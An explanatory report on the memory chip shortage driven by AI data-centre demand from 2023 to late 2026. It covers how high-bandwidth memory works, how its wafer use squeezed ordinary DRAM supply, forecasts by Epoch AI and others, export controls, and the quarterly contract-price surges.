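# Memory chip shortages from AI demand and forecasts that they would limit the AI buildout

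## Why AI computers need so much memory, and how memory chips are made and sold

A worldwide shortage of memory chips began in 2025 and had not ended by December 2026. Builders of data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) had bought nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory, a fast and costly kind. That left factories with less capacity to make ordinary memory, whose contract price rose by 90 to 95% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. Analysts began to ask whether memory would limit the growth of AI by capping how many AI chips anyone could build.

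### DRAM, flash and the AI accelerator

Dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, is the working memory of phones and computers. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024), a primer for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that each bit is stored in a cell of one transistor and one capacitor. A freshly written capacitor holds about 40,000 electrons. They leak away, so the chip has to read and rewrite its cells as often as every 32 milliseconds, and it loses its contents when the power goes off.

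SRAM, which sits on the processor die, is faster than DRAM but costs at least 100 times as much per byte, so designers use it sparingly. NAND flash, the storage in solid-state drives and phones, is cheaper than DRAM and keeps its data without power, but it is much too slow to feed a processor directly.

Makers sell DRAM in several forms: DDR5 for personal computers and servers, LPDDR for phones and laptops, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for AI chips. The memory cells and most of the manufacturing are much the same in all of them, but the circuits around the cells and the packaging differ. A wafer (the silicon disc on which chips are made) used for HBM could therefore have been used for laptop memory instead.

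To make HBM, a manufacturer stacks 8, 12 or more DRAM dies on a base die and connects them with through-silicon vias, wires that run vertically through the silicon. An AI accelerator, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, consists of one or more processor dies with HBM stacks right beside them, all mounted on a shared layer that carries the wiring. More than a thousand wires connect each stack to the processor. That is too many for a circuit board, so accelerators need advanced packaging such as CoWoS, a method from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

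Memory makes up most of the silicon in an AI accelerator. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, an engineer from the American memory maker Micron said it was around 90% of the silicon in a package with two GPUs, Tom's Hardware reported. The server also contains solid-state drives and ordinary processors with their own DRAM, so the AI buildout uses ordinary DRAM as well as HBM. One AI server has roughly eight to ten times as much DRAM as a traditional server, according to Fortune (2026).

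### Bandwidth

What the buyer of HBM pays for is bandwidth, the amount of data that moves per second. It equals the width of the connection in bits, times the number of transfers per second, divided by eight to turn bits into bytes. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, worked through the comparison in *Dylan Patel*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A stack of HBM4, the generation that arrived in 2026, is 2,048 bits wide and makes about 10 billion transfers a second:

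2,048 × 10 billion ÷ 8 ≈ 2.5 terabytes per second

A DDR5 channel is 64 bits wide and makes 6.4 to 8 billion transfers a second, which comes to 51 to 64 gigabytes per second. HBM is faster because it has 32 times as many wires, each running at about the same speed. The two have similar capacities. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares a 48-gigabyte HBM4 stack with a 64-gigabyte DDR5 module.

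Accelerators have gained bandwidth both from faster stacks and from more of them. These are Ma and Patterson's figures, with each generation at its top speed:

| HBM generation | Introduced | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Largest stack (GiB) | Nvidia GPU | Stacks per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 | 8 | V100 | 4 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 | 24 | A100 | 5 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 | 24 | H100 | 5 |
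| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 | 48 | B100 | 8 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 64 | Rubin R100 | 8 |

An accelerator cannot make up the difference with many DDR5 channels, because data enters and leaves a processor die at its edges, which have too little room for them. A die can measure at most 26 by 33 millimetres, and links to other chips usually occupy two of its four sides. One HBM4 stack takes up 11 to 13 millimetres of edge. In the same space, a designer could fit a DDR5 connection 64 bits wide, or 128 by a generous estimate. Even the 128-bit connection would carry only about 128 gigabytes per second.

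Dwarkesh Patel objected that AI agents working unattended for hours do not need instant replies, so slower accelerators could use ordinary DRAM, which provides three or four times as many bits per wafer as HBM. Dylan Patel answered that the right measure is bandwidth per wafer, not bits per wafer. Ma and Patterson's figures support him. Their HBM4 stack delivers about 34 gigabytes per second for each gigabyte it holds, and their DDR5 module about 0.8. Even if HBM needs three times the wafer area per gigabyte, a wafer of it still supplies about 14 times the bandwidth. Dylan Patel also argued that customers would not accept a slow model at a lower price, but this is a guess about the market and less certain than his point about bandwidth.

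### Why generating text uses so much bandwidth

A language model handles a request in two phases. It first reads the prompt, processing all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in parallel, and the speed of this phase is usually limited by how fast the processor can do arithmetic. Then it writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the processor has to fetch the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) from HBM again. It also has to fetch the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation at each step.

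The research group Epoch AI worked out what this involves in *Is a compute crunch coming?* Its example is Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. At half a byte per weight the model occupies 500 gigabytes. The rack's HBM has a combined bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second, so one pass over the weights takes

500 GB ÷ 576 TB/s ≈ 0.87 milliseconds.

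On top of that comes the KV cache of every user whom the rack is serving. For a conversation of about 8,500 tokens the cache is 265 mebibytes, which takes roughly half a microsecond to read. The time per step is then

0.87 ms + 0.0005 ms × number of users.

The amount of data a rack must read from the model's weights does not depend on the number of users. A rack serving one person would move 500 gigabytes for each token, while its arithmetic units sat almost idle. Operators therefore serve many users in one batch, so each pass over the weights produces a token for every user.

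With enough simultaneous users, memory is no longer the bottleneck. In Epoch AI's example, with the rack processing new prompts in the gaps, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at around 870 users. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, this happens at about 130 users, because the arithmetic grows faster with prompt length than the memory reading does. These thresholds assume that the hardware runs at its full rated speed. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 real test runs, the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and only 30% of their rated memory bandwidth (a figure that also reflects the time GPUs spend passing data to each other). At 30%, reading the weights once takes nearly 3 milliseconds, and memory remains the bottleneck at higher user counts than the ideal thresholds.

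Each GPU in that rack gets 8 terabytes per second from eight stacks of HBM. If each stack were replaced with a DDR5 channel at 64 gigabytes per second, reading the weights once would take about 14 milliseconds instead of 0.87, assuming the memory runs at its full rated speed.

Longer contexts need more memory because the KV cache grows in proportion to the length of the conversation. Scaled up to 128,000 tokens, Epoch AI's figure comes to a little over 4 gigabytes of cache per user. The caches of about 120 such users take up as much memory as the model's weights, and the rack must read all of them for every token. Kimi K2.6 is a favourable case because its design compresses the cache. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) wrote in *Scaling the Memory Wall* that contexts regularly ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens by August 2025. They pointed to "reasoning" models, which write out long chains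 of thought before they answer. Some operators coped by serving fewer users at once, which spreads the cost of reading the weights over fewer customers.

Between 2012 and 2022, by Ma and Patterson's count, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold, but their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Patel, Xie and Bennett observed that developers soon used each increase in HBM for bigger models and longer contexts, and that engineers stopped using memory-saving techniques until memory ran short again. Some designs use less memory, and the shortage gave AI firms a strong reason to adopt them.

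### The trade ratio

HBM uses far more silicon per bit than ordinary DRAM. The industry expresses this as a trade ratio, the number of bits of ordinary DRAM a maker gives up to produce one bit of HBM. In Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra cited a "3-to-1 trade ratio with DDR5" and said the ratio rises with each generation.

Part of the reason is the size of the die. To deliver data so quickly, an HBM4 die has 256 banks (blocks of cells that can work at the same time), compared with 32 in a DDR5 die, and every bank needs data paths and power. The through-silicon vias also take up room. Patel, Xie and Bennett compared two products of the South Korean maker SK Hynix and found that its DDR4 held 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, 1.85 times the 0.16 in its HBM3.

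Stacking then adds losses, because one bad joint can ruin a whole stack of good dies. If each joint succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of stacks with eight joints will work, and about 89% of stacks with twelve. (Patel, Xie and Bennett give 87% for the taller stack, slightly less than their own formula produces.) Real losses are greater, since small misalignments add up.

Die size and joints together account for a ratio of only about 2.1. The rest presumably comes from the growth of the dies since HBM3 and from the wafers, where Patel, Xie and Bennett think the yield problem is worse than in stacking. Micron's head of operations put the ratio at more than three in May 2026, according to Otto (2026), in *Micron*. In October Samsung said that larger dies and extra layers of metal wiring would be among the things limiting production of the next generations, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM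 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*.

Suppose that the world has 100 wafers, each good for one unit of ordinary DRAM, and that makers move 10 of them to HBM at a ratio of three to one. Ordinary DRAM falls from 100 units to 90. The 10 wafers yield 3.3 units of HBM. Total bit supply, the memory capacity that makers produce whatever the number of chips, drops to 93.3, a loss of 6.7% with every factory running flat out. In general, if a share *h* of wafers goes to HBM and the trade ratio is *r*, total bit supply is

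1 − *h* × (1 − 1/*r*)

of what it would be with no HBM at all.

The real shift was about this size. A Samsung executive said in September 2026 that HBM took about 20% of the industry's DRAM wafer capacity and would take nearly 30% in 2027. If the number of wafers stays constant, the formula gives a fall in total bits from 86.7 to 80, or 7.7%, and a fall in ordinary DRAM from 80 to 70, or 12.5%. The market researcher TrendForce forecast that HBM would take about 30% of wafers by the end of 2027 and supply about 13% of bits, as reported in 金融界's *三星高管预计HBM明年将占DRAM全球产能近三成，称或限制传统DRAM供应* (2026). As a check on the formula, those shares imply a trade ratio of 2.9.

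When a wafer moves from ordinary DRAM to HBM, ordinary DRAM output falls by one wafer's worth of bits. The ratio determines how few bits of HBM that wafer yields instead. 卜 counted the ratio twice in *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧*, mistakenly concluding that the squeeze on ordinary DRAM could be two to three times the change in HBM's share of wafers.

Memory makers accept getting a third as many bits from each wafer because HBM sells for more, about five times the price of DDR5 per bit by August 2026. HBM therefore brings in two-thirds more revenue per wafer, before the extra cost of stacking. The incentive shrinks as ordinary memory gets more expensive, and makers can switch wafers back to it. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels*, reported in July that Samsung and SK Hynix were giving their flexible capacity to server DDR5 and similar products,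 while still making the HBM volumes they had already promised.

### Three makers and two prices

Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all the world's DRAM. Patel, Koch and Tanj put their combined market share at more than 95% in 2024, and USC's *DRAM Deficit* put it at nearly 92% in 2026. CXMT, in China, is the most notable other maker.

Ordinary DRAM follows common standards, so one maker's chips can usually replace another's, and suppliers compete mostly on price. Large buyers negotiate a contract price for a month or a quarter. Other buyers, and large buyers that run short, pay the spot price for immediate delivery on the open market. Some customers sign long-term agreements that reserve memory for a year or more ahead, often with prepayment. How soon a price rise affects a buyer depends on the type of contract. Apple's contracts last from three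 months to a year, Dylan Patel said, while makers of cheaper phones have generally gone without long-term agreements. HBM is sold well in advance. By 17 December 2025, Micron had settled price and volume for all the HBM it would make in 2026.

Memory supply responds slowly to demand. A factory takes about two years to build, mostly because of its clean room, the dust-free hall where the machines stand. The maker must then install the machines and learn to run them with few defects. Micron's second factory in Idaho, for example, was to begin construction in 2026 and operate by the end of 2028, and its New York factory, with a groundbreaking in early 2026, was to supply memory only from 2030. Converting a factory that makes processors or NAND flash would also be slow, since DRAM needs a different set of machines.

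A faster way to increase supply is to move to a finer manufacturing process, which gets more bits out of each wafer. Samsung's 1c process yields about 70% more bits per wafer than its older 1a process, according to *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026). But these gains have slowed. DRAM density once rose about 100-fold in a decade, but it only doubled over the last decade. The capacitors are now so tall and thin, and hold so little charge, that each further reduction makes them harder to read. In December 2025, Micron expected industry DRAM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by around 20% in 2026, and said supply would limit that growth.

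### Why prices jump, and why they crash

When supply cannot grow for two years, only a higher price can reduce demand to match it, and most buyers of memory are reluctant to cut back. A phone maker cannot ship a phone without DRAM, and the owner of an AI accelerator loses more money from an idle chip than from expensive memory. A modest shortfall can therefore cause a large price increase. In a hypothetical example, buyers want 10% more memory than factories can produce. If each 1% rise in price reduces purchases by only 0.2%, the price has to rise by about 60% to close the gap. If each 1% rise reduces purchases by 0.5%, a 21% increase is enough.

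Buyers' fear of running out adds to the demand. Patel, Wang and Xie recall that during the Covid-19 pandemic, computer makers and cloud companies placed double and triple orders to make sure they got some memory chips, and memory makers could not tell real demand from panic buying.

Memory supply is also slow to fall when demand drops. Most of a factory's cost has been spent by the time it is built, so the owner does better to keep it running as long as the chips sell for more than the cash cost of making them. The consultancy McKinsey described how memory makers ran at full capacity even as demand fell, which turned slowdowns into severe gluts. Memory makers also keep moving to finer processes during a slump, which adds more bits to an oversupplied market.

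The memory industry has gone through repeated booms and busts, and several of the busts changed who led it. During the downturns of the 1970s, American firms cut investment while Japanese rivals added capacity, and most of the American firms, including Intel, eventually left the memory business. Samsung overtook the Japanese firms in the slump of the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle*.

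The memory boom that began in 1993 looks similar to the one in 2026. Windows raised the DRAM in a typical personal computer from 1 or 2 megabytes to between 4 and 8, just after a long downturn had discouraged DRAM makers from adding capacity. Gross margins at the leading suppliers rose well above 50%. Companies then announced about 50 factory projects in 1995 and 1996, the shortage became a surplus, and prices fell by more than 60%. About 20 significant companies made DRAM at the time.

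The DRAM market was oversupplied when the financial crisis hit in 2008. Makers cut world DRAM capacity by nearly 20%, according to TrendForce's *Major events in the 2008 DRAM industry* (2009). The German maker Qimonda filed for bankruptcy despite a state rescue plan. Forecasters did badly. In January 2008 an analyst at the research firm iSuppli predicted that DRAM revenue would grow by 0.2% that year, but the market collapsed, as Chip History's *The DRAM crash of 2008* recounts. Another iSuppli analyst told IEEE Spectrum during the bailouts that he had never believed the industry would shrink to two or three companies, but it very nearly has.

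Later booms were also short. Smartphones and the first large cloud data centres pushed prices up in 2010, but the contract price of one common DDR3 product then fell 46% between the first half of that year and November. Server demand brought record profits in 2018, and a slump followed in 2019. Patel, Wang and Xie note that earlier booms tended to end within one or two years, though they expected the AI boom to be bigger and last longer. DRAM has often been an exception to economists' general finding, repeated by PC Gamer, that prices fall more slowly than they rise.

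The pandemic boom peaked in 2021 and ended like the earlier ones. By the first quarter of 2023 there were 31 weeks of unsold memory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, and the makers were losing money. They decided not to build new factories, Dylan Patel said, just before AI companies began to need far more memory than the existing factories could make.

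## 2023 to mid-2025: high-bandwidth memory sells out

SK Hynix (2024) reported an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won for 2023, roughly $6 billion, as revenue fell 27% from the year before. It lost 3.4 trillion won in the first quarter alone, a company record, according to KED Global's *SK Hynix swings to profit; sees 60% surge in HBM demand*. SK Hynix cut production for about a year and planned to stay cautious in 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Escapes Deficit with 'HBM Effect'*. It also planned to increase capital spending as little as possible that year.

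SK Hynix lost money for most of 2023, but its sales of HBM3 that year were more than five times those of 2022. In the fourth quarter, its HBM revenue passed 1 trillion won for the first time, and the company made a small profit, its first in a year.

Micron's capacity shrank because finer manufacturing processes need more machines for each wafer, and the company took many of them from its older lines instead of buying new ones. In Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024), Mehrotra said that the company would end the fiscal year with a "low double-digit percentage" less wafer capacity than at its 2022 peak, and that he believed the whole industry was going the same way. Spending on chipmaking machines was to fall again that year. He said profits would have to improve significantly to support the investment needed for long-term growth.

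Micron still planned new factories in Idaho and New York, but made them conditional on US subsidies. By June 2024, it had a preliminary agreement for $6.1 billion in federal grants and was building in Idaho. Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024) put the first meaningful output from Idaho in fiscal 2027, and from New York in fiscal 2028 or later. In 2025 and 2026, the company would therefore have to rely largely on its existing factories.

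### Sold before it was made

Both companies soon found buyers for all the HBM they could make, and they found them earlier than memory makers were used to. These are the dates of their announcements:

| HBM to be made in | SK Hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Sold out: 21 February 2024 | Sold out: 20 March 2024 |
| 2025 | Almost sold out: 2 May 2024 | Mostly allocated: 20 March 2024; sold out: 26 June 2024 |
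| 2026 | Talks with main customers complete: 29 October 2025 | Price and volume agreed: 17 December 2025 |

Kitae Kim, SK Hynix's head of HBM sales, first announced that the company's 2024 supply had sold out in *Vice President Kitae Kim, Head of HBM Sales & Marketing*, an interview on its website. Clarke gives the date of the announcement in *Micron has also 'sold out' of HBM DRAMs for 2024*. In May 2024, chief executive Kwak Noh-jung said that the 2025 supply was nearly sold out too, and that he expected demand for AI memory to grow by about 60% a year (Fortune, 2024).

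The 2026 contracts took longer. Kwak told shareholders in March 2025 that he wanted to settle them by the end of June, according to KED Global's *SK Hynix aims to lock in all 2026 HBM orders by mid-2025*. On its October earnings call, the company said that it had settled them and that HBM supply would stay tight even in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025).

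"Sold out" here means that supply was committed in advance under contract. Micron said on its March 2024 earnings call that its HBM contracts fixed both volume and price and had stricter terms than usual (Insider Monkey, *Micron Technology, Inc. (NASDAQ:MU) Q2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*). It had settled both volume and price for 2024. For 2025, it had allocated most of the volume but agreed on only some of the prices, and it told analysts that negotiating so far ahead was unprecedented.

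A sold-out year means that the maker has a buyer for every stack it plans to make, but it doesn't show how many more stacks buyers would have taken. Makers would sell some HBM early even without a shortage, because it requires expensive investment and is slow to produce. By October 2025, HBM made up only about 20% of SK Hynix's DRAM shipments but an estimated half or more of its operating profit, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix*.

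### What forecasters expected in 2024

In August 2024 Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, a forecast of how large a single AI training run could be in 2030. Epoch AI considered electric power, chips, data and latency. For chips, it treated packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the main constraints, and processor wafer supply as a lesser one.

TSMC had recently expanded its CoWoS packaging by 30% to 100% a year, and it planned 60% a year through 2026. Forecasts for HBM were similar, with one analyst firm expecting production volume to grow by 45% a year until 2028. Epoch AI therefore assumed in its estimate that output of GPU dies would grow by 30% to 100% a year. Over the six years from 2024, annual growth of 30% would multiply yearly output by about 5, and growth of 100% would multiply it by 64.

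Epoch AI then checked that there would be enough wafers, assuming that the industry made 100,000 to 330,000 leading-edge wafers a month, that output would grow by 5% to 20% a year, and that about a fifth would go to data-centre GPUs. Finally, it worked out how much one company could use, assuming that a leading AI lab might own 10% to 40% of the world's stock of chips, put about 80% of them into training, and run them for two to nine months.

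The median result was 100 million H100-equivalents for training, enough for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100. The results ranged from 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, and from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 5,000 to 250,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4.

The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and at that pace it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. The median forecast was about 4.5 times that amount, so chip supply would slow the trend only near the bottom of the forecast range. Epoch AI also considered an extreme case in which TSMC devoted all its most advanced lines to GPUs, which raised the range to between 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

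In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Epoch AI's director Jaime Sevilla said that the constraint on GPU production was a lack of packaging machines. He said HBM "could potentially become a bottleneck", but that he knew less about it. He also thought TSMC might be wary of committing too much capacity to AI in case it proved a fad.

Epoch AI expected GPU output to grow about as fast as HBM supply. That would hold if the memory on each chip stayed roughly constant, but it was rising quickly. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, an H200 has 141, and the B300, which followed in 2025, has 288, though it is also a much more powerful chip.

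In December 2024 SemiAnalysis explained that designers wanted so much more memory because reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 needed a far larger KV cache for each user. Its *Nvidia's Christmas Present* simulated a large open model, Llama 405B, reading 1,000 tokens and writing 19,000. The model responded 43% faster on an H200 than on an H100, and the two chips differ only in that the H200 has more and faster memory. SemiAnalysis was right that, only months after Epoch AI's forecast, reasoning models had made memory more valuable relative to arithmetic.

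In March 2024 Micron's Mehrotra gave the plainest early warning about ordinary memory, saying that HBM's heavy use of wafers would contribute to tight DRAM supply "across all end markets". Micron stood to gain if customers believed this, but the reasoning was sound, and some customers acted on it. By June, makers of phones and personal computers were adding to their stocks, and many buyers were asking for 2025 contracts earlier than usual.

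HBM makers underestimated how fast the market would grow. Worldwide sales nearly doubled, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, much faster than the 60% annual growth Kwak had forecast. In December 2025 Micron forecast that the market would reach about $100 billion in 2028, two years earlier than it had expected.

### Packaging runs short first, then memory

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (May 2026) estimates which inputs had been scarce. It covers the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) for each quarter of 2024 and 2025, and tracks three inputs: the advanced logic wafers from which TSMC makes processor dies, CoWoS packaging, and HBM.

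None of the companies publishes these quantities, so Epoch AI estimated them. It began with the number of chips each designer sold, mostly inferred from revenue. It then added chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold, using the inventories in their accounts. Finally, it dated the use of HBM and packaging about eight weeks earlier, because they go into a chip well before it reaches a customer.

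The next step, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, turns chips into parts. For HBM the formula is

spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

The yield is the share of packages that work. It matters because a failed package takes its memory stacks with it. At an invented price of $10 per gigabyte and a yield of 95%, a million B300s would need

1,000,000 × 288 × $10 ÷ 0.95 ≈ $3.0 billion of HBM.

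Epoch AI started its estimate of total HBM supply from Micron's estimates of the world HBM market. It split the annual figures into quarters by dividing a maker's HBM revenue by its market share. For example, if a company with half the market sells $3 billion of HBM, the whole market is $6 billion. Epoch AI estimated packaging supply by drawing a straight line between analysts' estimates of TSMC's capacity at the end of each year. It estimated logic supply by dividing TSMC's revenue from advanced wafers by an estimated price per wafer and adding a small amount for TSMC's competitors.

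Dividing what the four designers used by the total gives these shares:

| Quarter | World HBM market | Four designers' share of HBM | Four designers' share of CoWoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | $7.5 billion | 64% | 98% |
| Q1 2025 | $6.5 billion | 85% | 99% |
| Q4 2025 | $11.2 billion | 97% | 84% |

Packaging was the tightest input until early 2025. TSMC then increased its CoWoS capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month to 66,000 over the year, and packaging supply loosened somewhat. HBM became scarcer as Nvidia moved to chips with more memory. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, and its share of the world HBM market rose from 46% to 69%.

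Packaging capacity grew about 70% in 2025 and the HBM market grew 94% by value, both within the 30% to 100% range that Epoch AI had assumed in 2024. The supply of computing hardware kept growing quickly during the shortage. In Epoch AI's shipment data, the total bandwidth of the HBM shipped with AI chips grew by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year.

For all of 2025, Epoch AI found in a companion analysis that the four designers took over 90% of both HBM (by value) and CoWoS, but only about 12% of advanced logic. The *Methodology* gives slightly lower figures of about 90%, 87% and 10%. The two calculations use different time lags and treat inventories differently, so the gap shows roughly how much such choices affect the estimates.

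To measure the uncertainty, Epoch AI ran its model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs, according to its *FAQ*. In about 5% of the runs, the four designers used more HBM in 2025 than the world produced, which is impossible, but the annual totals are otherwise reliable. TrendForce separately estimated Nvidia's share of the HBM market at 68%, compared with Epoch AI's 69%.

The quarterly figures are less reliable. Nvidia's year-end accounts ran to late January 2026, so the 97% for the last quarter of 2025 probably includes some memory that Nvidia used that month. But Epoch AI left out any HBM that suppliers held in stock for Google and Amazon, which would make the true share higher.

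The designers' shares of HBM purchases can't prove a shortage on their own. HBM has hardly any use outside AI chips, so AI chip designers would buy nearly all of it even in a glut. The evidence of a shortage is the shares combined with the sold-out order books and the makers' inability to expand quickly. In 2024, SK Hynix and Micron were already sold out, yet the four designers bought only about two-thirds of the world's HBM. Much of the rest went to China.

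### Export controls and Chinese stockpiling

At the end of December 2024, new US export controls on HBM took effect and all but closed the Chinese market to the three big makers. Chinese companies had stocked up beforehand. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to them in December alone, according to SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI assumed that most were 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM2E, an older generation, at $12 to $15 per gigabyte:

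7 million × 16 × $12 to $15 ≈ $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion

Huawei's Ascend 910B, a Chinese AI accelerator, uses four such stacks, so that month's shipments would be enough for about 1.75 million accelerators.

The stockpiling appears in Epoch AI's figures as HBM that the four American designers did not buy. This remainder fell from about $2.65 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $940 million in the first quarter of 2025, while the four designers' own purchases rose by only about $0.7 billion. So the jump in their share between those quarters, from 64% to 85%, was due more to the loss of Chinese buyers than to American demand. American demand mattered more later in 2025, when the four designers' purchases roughly doubled.

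Epoch AI concluded that the controls had redirected a meaningful share of HBM to American chip designers. Nvidia's newest chips do not use HBM2E, so the controls can't have redirected the HBM2E stacks themselves. The gain depended on how quickly Samsung could switch its HBM2E production lines to newer generations.

Export controls on finished chips also left memory in unsold inventory. In April 2025, the US restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China, and Nvidia then wrote off inventory equivalent to about 600,000 to 700,000 H20s. At the end of 2025, Nvidia also had about 700,000 unsold H200s, which it probably planned to sell to Chinese customers once the US government allowed it. At 141 gigabytes each, those H200s held as much HBM as about 340,000 B300s, in the quarter when HBM was scarcest.

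### Outbidding phone makers

HBM became by far the largest part of what it cost to make an AI chip. These are Epoch AI's estimates of the four designers' total spending on components:

| Component | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Logic | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |
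| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion |

HBM accounted for almost two-thirds of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component cost rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. Counting only the uncertainty in HBM's cost, the ranges are 48–56% and 60–67%, so the rise looks real. The ranges overlap only if the cost of every other component is also at the opposite end of its range from HBM's.

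Components are a small part of what customers pay, however. Epoch AI estimated that the parts of an H200 cost $3,480, and in 2024 it had estimated the price of an H100 at around $30,000. If HBM makes up 60% of the parts cost, doubling its price would add about $2,100 to the cost of the chip. Nvidia could absorb that increase or pass it on, which few other buyers of silicon could do.

AI chip designers can use this spending power to get more logic wafers fairly quickly, because TSMC's advanced lines also make processors for phones and personal computers. In 2025 Apple alone probably used more of the 3-nanometre wafers than all four AI chip designers together. Nvidia can offer TSMC a higher price to get wafers for GPUs that would otherwise have gone into phones. The four designers used only about an eighth of the supply, so they had many other customers to outbid. Epoch AI expected outbidding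 them to get harder as AI chips moved to the 3-nanometre process.

HBM has no such reserve because nearly all of it already goes into AI accelerators. One AI company can outbid another, but together they cannot get more until the makers add capacity, which requires DRAM wafers and equipment for drilling, stacking and testing. Micron broke ground on an HBM packaging plant in Singapore in January 2025 and expected it to add capacity from 2027, according to its *Fiscal Q2 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). Until then, Micron planned to increase HBM output in its existing factories.

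Epoch AI noted in 2024 that much of the growth in HBM came from capacity that had been making ordinary DRAM. By paying more for HBM, AI companies were in effect outbidding phone and computer makers for memory wafers. SK Hynix said on its October 2025 call that prioritizing HBM was limiting the supply of general-purpose memory, and that its DRAM and NAND flash for 2026 were now "virtually sold out" too.

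## September 2025 to late 2026: DRAM prices multiply

As late as 10 September 2025, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) raised the outlook for server demand in 2026 but still forecast that DRAM prices would fall in the first half of that year, though by less than previously expected. By 3 October the firm had reversed its forecast, and TrendForce's *2026 Memory Price Forecast* (2025) predicted a "structural" rise in both DRAM and NAND prices despite weak consumer demand.

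### The price record

Every quarter, TrendForce forecasts the percentage change in contract prices from the quarter before. The table shows its figures for conventional DRAM, meaning all DRAM except HBM, but the revenue column includes HBM.

| Quarter | Earlier forecast | Revised forecast | Outcome | World DRAM revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 8–13% | 18–23%, then 45–50% | 45–50% | $53.6 billion |
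| Q1 2026 | 55–60% | 90–95% | 93–98% | $97.0 billion |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% | – | – | $154.7 billion |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | – | – | $192.6 billion |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | – | – | – |

TrendForce (2025) first revised the forecast on 29 October 2025, while buyers and sellers were still negotiating the quarter's prices. A month later the forecast was for a 45–50% rise, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025), and TrendForce (2026) later confirmed that prices had risen by that much.

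On 5 January 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026) forecast that DRAM prices would rise 55–60% in the first quarter. Four weeks later, TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) raised the forecast to 90–95%, a figure Tom's Hardware was still quoting in August. Prices actually rose about 93–98%, according to Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026).

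Using the midpoint of each range, the two earlier forecasts imply that prices would rise to about 1.7 times their third-quarter 2025 level by the first quarter of 2026 (1.105 × 1.575), but prices rose to about 2.9 times that level (1.475 × 1.955).

Counterpoint Research, a rival market research firm, made a less accurate forecast. Its research director, Hwang (2025), expected a rise of 15–20% in the first quarter of 2026, but Counterpoint later put the actual increase at 80–90%, according to GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026* (2026). Its analyst Jeongku Choi correctly predicted in the firm's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices* (2025) that the increases would ease from the second half of 2026.

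TrendForce expected price increases to slow in the second half of 2026. Its *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast a rise of 58–63% for the second quarter, but *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast only 13–18% for the third. Makers of phones and personal computers had reached the limit of what they could afford. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reported that TrendForce forecast 10–15% for the fourth quarter.

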